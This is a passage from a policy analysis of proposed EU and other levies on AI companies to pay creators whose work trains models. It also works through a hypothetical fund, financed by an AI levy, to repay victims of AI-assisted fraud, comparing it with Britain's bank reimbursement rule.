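| Senftleben's basic payment | Output that would qualify for copyright if a person had made it | The volume of such output | Members of collecting societies who stay in the scheme | The right to refuse training, unless they leave |
| Drexl's revenue share | Making AI output possible in the country | Revenue of AI providers and commercial users | Authors only, whether or not AI used their work | The right to refuse training, at least where output copies nothing |
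| Open Future's fund | Selling access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content | EU revenue from model access | Creators and rightholders, plus libraries, open knowledge projects and public media | The right to refuse training on openly available work |
| German government's output payment | Generating content that competes with human work | Not yet public | Rightholders who release their works for training free of charge | Individual fees for training, unless they refuse the scheme |

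The German design charges companies for competing with creators, but it pays only creators who let the companies use their work. An illustrator who refuses may lose as many customers as one who agrees, yet she would get nothing. Paying only those who agree makes much more sense as a price for permission than as compensation for a loss.

Under Senftleben's scheme, every member of a collecting society receives the basic payment unless they tell the society that they are leaving, whether to sell their own licence or to keep their work out of training. The German government would pay creators who release their works and let those who object negotiate for themselves. If creators who do nothing are not treated as having released their works, the German scheme will miss many of the small creators it is meant to reach, because they may never hear of it.

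Open Future would let creators keep work out of training only by restricting access to it, for example behind a paywall. A newspaper can do that easily, but an illustrator who finds clients through an open online portfolio would have to choose between hiding it and letting developers train on it.

The fund also wouldn't cover AI systems that look up current articles and summarise them, so a news site that loses readers this way would still need a licence or a new legal right. The German government wants the Commission to examine whether copyright law has a gap here.

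Open Future consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, though it takes sole responsibility for its proposal. Small developers have good reasons to prefer a levy. At a rate of 2 per cent, a company that earns €100 million a year would owe €2 million, while negotiating with thousands of publishers could cost it far more. Its largest American rivals can afford both the lawyers and the licences. Under Open Future's plan, developers could also release models under open-source licences without paying unless someone sold access to them.

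One reason for that exemption comes from the law professor Katharina de la Durantaye, who argues that basic models are building blocks for many applications and don't themselves replace human works, and that openness improves safety and competition. On this view, the charge should apply to the finished service that competes with a composer, and a model that sorts medical records should not be subject to a charge for music.

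### The timetable in Brussels

Reports differ on how many governments want new copyright rules, mainly because the number grew. Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) counted Germany and ten other countries on 17 November. Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026) counted Germany and 14 others, including France, Poland and Spain, by the culture ministers' meeting on 20 November. Some accounts count only the 14 that joined Germany.

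Fifteen of the EU's 27 governments have asked the Commission to propose legislation soon. That is the minimum number needed to pass an ordinary law, provided they also represent 65 per cent of the EU's population, but they may not agree on a levy. *EU Copyright Reform* (Drexl, 2026) notes that the European Parliament has also called for reform. The Commission has finished its consultation but has not published a draft. Parliament and the member states will have to negotiate over whatever it proposes in 2027, so creators are unlikely to receive any money before 2028.

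The legal form of the payment could determine whether the EU adopts it. EU countries can pass copyright rules by majority, but tax measures need unanimity, so a single government could block a levy that counted as a tax. A payment for the use of works looks most like copyright. Drexl's revenue share does not depend on use, so it is easier to challenge as a tax, although Drexl points to rights in EU copyright law that already share revenue between publishers and authors.

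Cornelißen notes that collecting societies were early promoters of a charge on output and would benefit from it, because they deduct their costs from the money they handle. In November 2025, an executive of VG Wort, the German society for writers, described a similar right, stressing that this was a personal view. In February 2026, GEMA asked that any payment scheme include output. There is no evidence that the government took the idea from them. Still, given what happened at Spain's SGAE, before the societies start collecting the money, the law should settle how they will divide it.

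### Statutory licences in Australia and elsewhere

Australia has considered a route closer to ordinary licensing. In October 2025 its attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out an exception that would have let AI developers train on copyright works without permission or payment. She asked an advisory group of copyright and technology representatives to consider whether to have a paid collective licence or leave licensing to voluntary deals. In December the Productivity Commission, which advises on economic policy, recommended that the government watch how the market developed before changing the law.

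Under a statutory licence, the law permits a use and the user has to pay for it. Australian schools already copy books and articles this way and pay a collecting society. The advantage over a general levy is that each payment is tied to a particular use, which may also help the scheme survive a constitutional challenge. The sellers of blank tapes who defeated Australia's copying royalty in 1993 had not copied anything themselves, whereas an AI developer would be paying for its own copying. But a translator whose work no developer has copied would get nothing.

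India's government is considering a compulsory payment for AI training, set as a share of revenue. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* describes a December 2025 working paper that would send the money to registered rightholders through collecting societies, and criticizes the plan for ignoring projects such as Wikipedia, which developers also train on. In Britain, the Web Science Institute at the University of Southampton has proposed a compulsory licence as a condition of selling AI in the country, along with disclosure of training data and a body to audit it. The legal scholar Geiger (2025) bases a similar payment on human rights, arguing that authors should receive fair pay when a company uses their work commercially, but that the rights to science and culture also protect the freedom to train AI.

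### The case for licences instead

The most basic objection to a levy is that it takes away authors' control over their work. Copyright normally lets them refuse a use, and some would refuse AI training at any price. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), a submission to the Bundestag from an alliance of German creators' organisations, calls for developers to train only on works whose owners have opted in. Senftleben accepts that authors would lose their veto if a compulsory payment replaced licences completely. He suggests making AI companies filter out recognisable copies, which would protect an author's sentences but would not satisfy someone who objects to their work being used in training at all.

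Senftleben's basic payment and the German plan both let authors opt out, but opting out works only if developers respect the decision and authors can check that they have. It also does little about models already trained on the work, since developers can't easily remove a single book from them.

Critics also expect the rate to be too low, because a legislature would set it under pressure from companies that care about it far more than the public does. Suppose a newspaper could sell access to its archive for €5 million a year but would receive €200,000 from a levy. If it could not leave the scheme, it would lose €4.8 million a year, and the AI companies would keep most of that money.

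Letting strong sellers leave creates a different problem. Suppose a 2 per cent levy on an AI company's revenue comes to €20 million. A large record label leaves the scheme and charges the company €15 million for a licence. The company will ask to deduct the licence fee from the levy. If the law allows this, €5 million remains for the creators who can't sell a licence. If not, the company pays €35 million and has a reason to refuse the label's next offer. Senftleben considers charging both in full, and acknowledges that this would be a heavy burden on the AI industry.

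A levy might also damage the licensing market before it matures. Warner Music and Universal Music have made deals with the AI music generators Suno and Udio, respectively. An AI company has little reason to sign such a deal if the law will soon give it the same permission for a fixed percentage. Even debate about a levy can lead companies to wait. Open Future's plan would preserve part of the market, since developers would still need licences for work behind paywalls and for current articles that their systems look up.

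The German government warns that new rules could make basic AI models more expensive or harder to obtain. A levy as small as 2 per cent is unlikely to keep a company out of Europe, but having to prove that its use of every work in a training set complied with EU law might.

### Who collects the licence money?

Licensing's main weakness is that it reaches few creators. Senftleben points out that an AI company wants large catalogues and cannot afford to negotiate with every photographer and poet. Collecting societies could negotiate for these creators, but they often hold only the rights and not the digital files, which a publisher can hand over as soon as it signs.

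Money paid to a publisher may also never reach the author. An author who sold all rights for a single fee usually has no claim to a share. An author entitled to part of any licence income could still lose out if the publisher called the deal a "data supply agreement". Germany and some other countries give authors a right to fair pay whatever their contract says, but authors rarely enforce it because they fear that producers will stop hiring them.

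Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, examined this problem in an October 2026 paper. Her central distinction, as described in Rijo (2026), *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, is that human rights treaties protect the interests of a work's author, while copyright protects whoever owns it, often a company. The European Parliament has described unlicensed training as a violation of creators' fundamental rights. Izyumenko replies that payments made in the name of those rights could end up "leaving creators themselves with little or nothing".

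She also finds weaknesses in the alternatives, including a general AI levy for culture and a legal right to a small payment for each creator. The levy might fund institutions, as some copying levies do, and the payment might be too small to matter. Her argument therefore supports reserving a share for authors under any system, including licensing, but does not by itself favour a levy.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which is often cited as proof that creators can do well without a levy, covered piracy claims and was not a payment for training. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training an AI model on books was lawful under US copyright law, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Under the judge's reasoning, a developer that bought and scanned the same books would have owed nothing.

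The settlement covered about 480,000 titles, at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, many of them duplicates, but a title qualified only if someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. This excluded many foreign and self-published books. For most general-interest books, the default was an equal split between author and publisher, so the author got about $1,500 before fees. That is far more than any levy now under discussion would pay, but it went to a small minority of the people whose books Anthropic had copied.

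Voluntary schemes can spread the money more widely, but they can't make the largest companies join. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, a commentary on a Dutch language model built only from material its developers have permission to use, says the project has "reinvented a levy by contract". The commercial developers with most of the revenue would never sign such a contract, so there is little money to share.

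A levy could also improve licensing. Under Senftleben's scheme, authors would know how much the basic payment was worth. If it came to €70 a year and a publisher's licence brought an author €40, the author could see that the publisher had made a poor deal or kept too much of the money.

### How much would an author receive?

The average payment from a levy on revenue is

payment per creator = *r* × *R* × *s* ÷ *N*,

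where *r* is the rate, *R* is annual AI revenue in the EU, *s* is the share of the levy that reaches individual creators, and *N* is the number of creators who share it.

Suppose AI companies earn €20 billion a year in the EU and two million creators are eligible. Suppose also that collecting societies keep 10 per cent of the levy for their costs, libraries and similar bodies get 20 per cent of the rest, and creators split the remainder equally with their publishers or labels. Creators would then receive 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36 per cent, of the levy. All these figures are assumptions. Open Future proposes a fund that would be divided in a similar way, but it has not specified the size of each share.

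| Rate | Levy raises | Reaches creators | Average per creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €200 million | €72 million | €36 a year |
| 2% | €400 million | €144 million | €72 a year |
| 3% | €600 million | €216 million | €108 a year |

If the money went only to authors, as Drexl proposes, the range would be €90 to €270. Faster growth in AI revenue would raise every figure in proportion. At €72 a year, an author would need about 20 years to collect as much as one qualifying book earned under the Anthropic settlement (ignoring exchange rates and legal fees).

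Most creators would get less than the average, because collecting societies pay popular authors more. If the top tenth received 70 per cent of the money from a 2 per cent levy, they would get about €504 each and everyone else would get €24. Neither sum would replace much of the income of an illustrator who had lost €10,000 a year in commissions. A levy spread across all creators is a small royalty, and its supporters should not describe it as compensation for lost work.

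The same money could make a real difference to fewer people. Senftleben proposed in 2023 to put it into social and cultural funds for authors. The €144 million from a 2 per cent levy would pay for 28,800 grants of €5,000, enough for about one creator in 70. The fund would have to decide who had lost work because of AI. It could look for a sharp fall in creative income, though that would include people who had been ill or whose work had gone out of fashion. The fund would also resemble unemployment insurance for one group of professions, and a call-centre worker who had lost her job to the same AI model could fairly object to being excluded.

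## A worked example: a fund for victims of AI-assisted fraud

Fraud victims can often prove exactly how much they lost, which few illustrators or translators can do. Suppose a legislature wants to charge AI companies a percentage of their revenue to repay people whom criminals have cheated with cloned voices, faked video or machine-written messages. It needs an estimate of the losses, a rule about who can claim, and a good reason to charge AI companies rather than, say, banks.

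### How much fraud involves AI?

People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this. Complaints with some link to AI made up 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of losses, so their average loss was about twice the overall average. AI's real share may be higher, because victims do not always notice when AI is used. Victims of investment scams linked only $632 million of their $8.6 billion in losses to AI.

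Most victims never contact the FBI. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), based on a survey of 5,173 American adults, estimates that scams cost Americans $68 billion in 2025. Victims reported only 13 per cent of scams to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. They thought 12 per cent of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, though Gallup warns that victims may not notice it. If AI scams cost more than others, as the FBI's figures suggest, AI's share of the losses would be higher than its share of scams.

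The Consumer Federation of America puts total losses at $148.2 billion and AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation based its estimate on the FBI's figures, and both of its numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so they are not independent evidence of AI's share. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) mentions estimates of more than $500 billion a year, which is close to one estimate of worldwide consumer losses.

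Britain's figures come from banks' records of confirmed cases. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, puts losses at £1.28 billion in 2025. Payment Expert (2026) divides this into £703.4 million of unauthorised fraud, mostly on cards, and £576.4 million of authorised fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. Cloned voices and faked videos are most useful for authorised fraud, because the criminal has to persuade the victim.

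None of these figures measures how much fraud AI caused. They leave out cases where the use of AI went undetected and include scams that would have succeeded without it, so nobody knows whether the estimates of 4 and 12 per cent are too low or too high.

### Setting the rate

The rate the levy needs is

*t* = *a* × *c* × *L* × (1 + *m*) ÷ *B*,

where *L* is yearly fraud losses, *a* is the share due to AI, *c* is the part of those losses that the fund repays, *m* is running costs as a share of payouts, and *B* is taxable AI revenue.

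Suppose losses are $20 billion and AI is responsible for a fifth of them, or $4 billion. The fund repays half of that, $2 billion, and running costs of 15 per cent bring the total to $2.3 billion. If AI companies have $150 billion of taxable revenue, the rate is about 1.5 per cent.

Britain provides real values for *c* and *m* because banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse many fraud victims there since October 2024. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, firms now repay 65 per cent of losses from authorised fraud. The rule added £13 million to £14 million a year in administrative costs, about 6 per cent of the money repaid. The table uses these values with the American fraud estimates, but the $150 billion of revenue remains an assumption.

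| Source of the figures | Yearly losses | Share due to AI | Part repaid | Running costs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, low AI share | $20 billion | 5% | 50% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Invented, middle | $20 billion | 20% | 50% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Invented, high AI share | $20 billion | 50% | 50% | 15% | 3.8% |
| FBI complaints | $20.9 billion | 4.3% | 65% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Consumer Federation of America | $148.2 billion | 4.3% | 65% | 6% | 2.9% |
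| Gallup survey | $68 billion | 12% | 65% | 6% | 3.7% |

The rate based on Gallup's survey is about nine times the rate based on FBI complaints. Running costs affect the rate much less. The British figure of 6 per cent is a minimum because it leaves out what firms already spent on handling claims. In the US vaccine fund, lawyers' fees and costs recently came to about 45 per cent of awards, and using that figure instead would raise the rate by just over a third.

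The levy rate depends as much on revenue as on losses. If AI companies had only $30 billion of taxable revenue, every rate would be five times as high, or about 2 per cent with the FBI's figures and nearly 19 per cent with Gallup's. The revenue also has to come from the country whose victims the fund repays, because dividing American losses by worldwide revenue would make the rate look too low.

The fund would also change *L*, because people have more reason to report a fraud if they might get money back. Suppose the state set the rate at 1.5 per cent, expecting $20 billion of losses, and victims then reported $68 billion. If AI's share was still a fifth, the fund's $2 billion would repay only 15 per cent of AI-related losses instead of half. It would be safer to start with a low repayment and raise it once the number of claims was clear.

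### Must victims prove that AI was involved?

The fund could repay half the losses of victims who show that the criminal used AI, or it could repay every fraud victim a smaller fraction without asking about AI. If AI causes a fifth of losses, that fraction is a fifth of a half, or 10 per cent. A family that lost $40,000 to a cloned voice would get $20,000 under the first rule if it could show that the criminal used AI, and nothing if it couldn't. Under the second rule it would get $4,000.

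In an invented example, 1,000 people lose $10,000 each to fraud, and 200 of them are victims of AI-assisted fraud. Under the proof rule, 60 of these 200 victims can prove that AI was used, and 40 other people wrongly convince the fund that it was used against them. The fund pays all 100 people $5,000 each, so two-fifths of its $500,000 goes to people AI did not harm, and 140 of the 200 victims get nothing. Under the fraction rule, all 1,000 people get $1,000 each. AI companies pay $1 million, which is half of the harm AI did, but four-fifths of the money goes to people AI did not harm.

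The fraction rule therefore collects the right total from AI companies but distributes it badly. The proof rule has a worse flaw. It would tend to reject victims of the most convincing fakes, because they are the least likely to notice the fake or keep a recording. A list of scams presumed to involve AI, like a vaccine injury table, would not help much, since criminals also run most of those scams without AI.

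Proving that AI was used in each fraud would also be expensive. The FBI received about 450,000 complaints of internet fraud in 2025. If all those people applied and each technical examination cost $2,000, the total would be $900 million, or 45 per cent of the $2 billion in payouts. The fraction rule needs only a random sample to estimate AI's share, and examining 2,000 claims would cost $4 million. If investigators found AI in a fifth of them, the margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points either way (treating all losses as equal), so the levy rate would be between 1.4 and 1.7 per cent. A larger sample wouldn't correct for fakes that the investigators also missed.

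Small claims are a problem for the fraction rule. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, so a typical victim would receive $50, which might be less than the cost of processing the claim. A minimum loss of $2,000 would probably exclude about three-quarters of victims while leaving most of the money lost eligible. But small losses can hurt. One woman told Gallup that $100 could have paid for a month's petrol, and that her household already relied on food pantries.

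If general taxation funded compensation for fraud that did not involve AI, the state could repay half of every victim's losses. With the figures in the middle row, the levy would provide $2.3 billion and taxpayers $9.2 billion. This would be the fairest arrangement for victims, but a legislature that wanted an AI levy to avoid raising other taxes would probably reject it.

### False claims and careless victims

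Any fund that repays fraud losses attracts people who make false claims. In Britain, firms rejected only 0.5 per cent of claims by value as false, although a few told Frontier Economics that they suspected more false claims than they could prove. An AI fund might do worse. A British payment passes between two firms that know who their customers are, whereas someone claiming a cryptocurrency loss may secretly own the account that received the money.

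The fraction rule makes lying less profitable. A fake loss of $10,000 would earn $1,000, compared with $5,000 under the proof rule. The proof rule also tempts real victims to lie about how the criminal cheated them. Someone who fell for an ordinary phone call could use a cheap voice-cloning tool to fake the recording that the fund asked for.

Repayment might also make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. British firms can refuse to repay customers who ignored warnings or were otherwise not cautious enough, and they reject about 3 per cent of claims for this reason. Frontier Economics found no evidence that people had become less careful. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise mentions no significant moral hazard. But only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and the rest had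 no reason to become less careful because of it. The risk is smaller under the fraction rule, because victims still bear nine-tenths of the loss.

### Making the banks pay

Britain's reimbursement rule is the main alternative to a levy, because it charges firms that handled the victim's money. It applies when criminals trick consumers, very small businesses or charities into sending money to another British account. The sender's firm has to repay the victim, usually within five business days and up to £85,000 per claim, and the recipient's firm covers half the cost. Firms may deduct up to £100 from the repayment. The deduction and the requirement that victims act with caution do not apply to people whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

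The victim never has to show what technology the criminal used. This helps to explain why firms close 82 per cent of claims within five business days, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026), while the US vaccine programme takes two to three years. The PSR also says firms repaid £316 million in the first 18 months of the rule, or 88 per cent of the money lost in the cases it covers. Frontier Economics' figure of 65 per cent includes losses outside the rule. Firms already repaid 54 per cent before the rule began, mainly under a voluntary code.

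The rule also seems to have prevented some fraud. Frontier Economics compared the rule's first year with 2023, allowing for a regular summer peak, and found that authorised fraud over the main payment system had fallen by 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. But UK Finance reports that authorised fraud rose by 19 per cent in 2025. The figures differ mainly because UK Finance counts cases when firms close them, while Frontier Economics counts them when the scam took place. Victims of investment scams can take more than a year to come forward, so many cases closed in 2025 began before the rule took effect.

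Other changes could have contributed to the fall, and there was no comparison group to test this because the rule applied to the whole market at once. The best evidence that the rule mattered comes from differences between firms. The five whose customers had received the most stolen money, relative to their total payments, reduced it by between 52 and 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest rates reduced it by at most 23 per cent. Part of this difference could be chance, because firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year. But several firms told the evaluators that having to repay victims had led them to invest in better checks.

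It is less clear whether the rule was worth its cost. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Criminals may also have switched to payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover and where losses rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, its net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. That range already includes an estimated £18 million fall in scams that victims had not yet reported. Frontier Economics thinks the true result is better, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

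Banks have a much stronger incentive to prevent fraud under this rule than AI companies would have under a flat levy. If a bank spends £1 million on checks that stop £3 million of fraud, it avoids repaying £1.5 million, its half of the losses, and saves £500,000 overall. An AI levy would give the bank no reason to pay for the checks.

Banks object that they are paying for other companies' failures. UK Finance says that 66 per cent of authorised fraud cases start online and another 17 per cent start through phone networks, and it wants technology and phone companies to contribute. Its members would save money if they did, but the argument is reasonable because a bank sees only the payment, while a social media company can remove the fake advertisement. The PSR also wants these companies to do more and plans to publish data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

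### The losses that banks would not repay

A country with a rule like Britain's would need an AI levy mainly for losses that the rule does not cover, which could be most of the total. The British rule does not cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and cryptocurrency featured in $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI. Repaying half of that $659 million, with running costs of 15 per cent, would take about $379 million a year. On $150 billion of revenue, the levy would be a quarter of 1 per cent.

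Suppose a retired teacher sees a faked video of a celebrity recommending an investment. She sends the fraudster $15,000 from her bank account and $25,000 in cryptocurrency. Under a British-style rule, the banks repay the $15,000. She claims the $25,000 from the fund, using the exchange's records and a police report. AI accounts for 5.8 per cent of reported cryptocurrency losses, and under the fraction rule the fund pays half of that share, so she gets 2.9 per cent of the $25,000, or about $725. If AI's true share were 20 per cent, she would get $2,500.

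Either payment is small for somebody who lost $25,000. Requiring cryptocurrency exchanges to repay victims, as banks do, would help her much more and give exchanges a reason to stop suspicious transfers. Criminals would then look for exchanges in countries without such a rule, and an AI levy could help with the remaining losses. She should also keep her right to sue.

### When nobody can claim: trust in information

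Fraud also harms people who never lose money to a criminal. One woman who lost money to a fake advertisement told Gallup she was afraid to buy her daughter's birthday jewellery from another website. She could claim the money she had lost, but the honest seller who missed a sale could not claim for it and would never know about it. Convincing fakes similarly damage trust in news, recordings and official messages.

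With no claimants to pay, a fund for this harm could only buy public goods, which are things that many people can use at once and that are hard to reserve for those who pay. Examples include a free service for checking suspicious recordings, or police work against the groups that make them. The legislature would choose a budget, *G*, and set the rate at

*t* = *G* × (1 + *m*) ÷ *B*.

A budget of $300 million, with the same running costs and revenue as before, would need a levy of 0.23 per cent.

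Spending on public goods can also prevent fraud. British banks fund a specialist police unit that, by UK Finance's estimate, prevented £273 million of theft in 2025, up from £65 million the year before. That jump suggests that one year's figure is a poor guide to the next. UK Finance also shared intelligence with a large online platform, which then detected 30 per cent more fraudulent advertisements. Preventing fraud spares people the distress as well as the loss, but it does not help those who have already been defrauded.

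Success in restoring trust is harder to measure, because a campaign against fakes can make people suspicious of everything. Suppose a campaign reduces the share of genuine recordings that people believe from 90 to 70 per cent, and the share of fakes they believe from 60 to 40 per cent. They fall for fewer fakes, but they are no better at telling the two apart. The government could test a checking service in a few regions and expand it only if people there rejected more fakes without rejecting more genuine recordings.

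These programmes are also easier to cut than payments to victims. Claimants would complain within weeks if a fraud fund stopped paying, whereas few people would know which fakes a checking service had missed after it lost half its budget.
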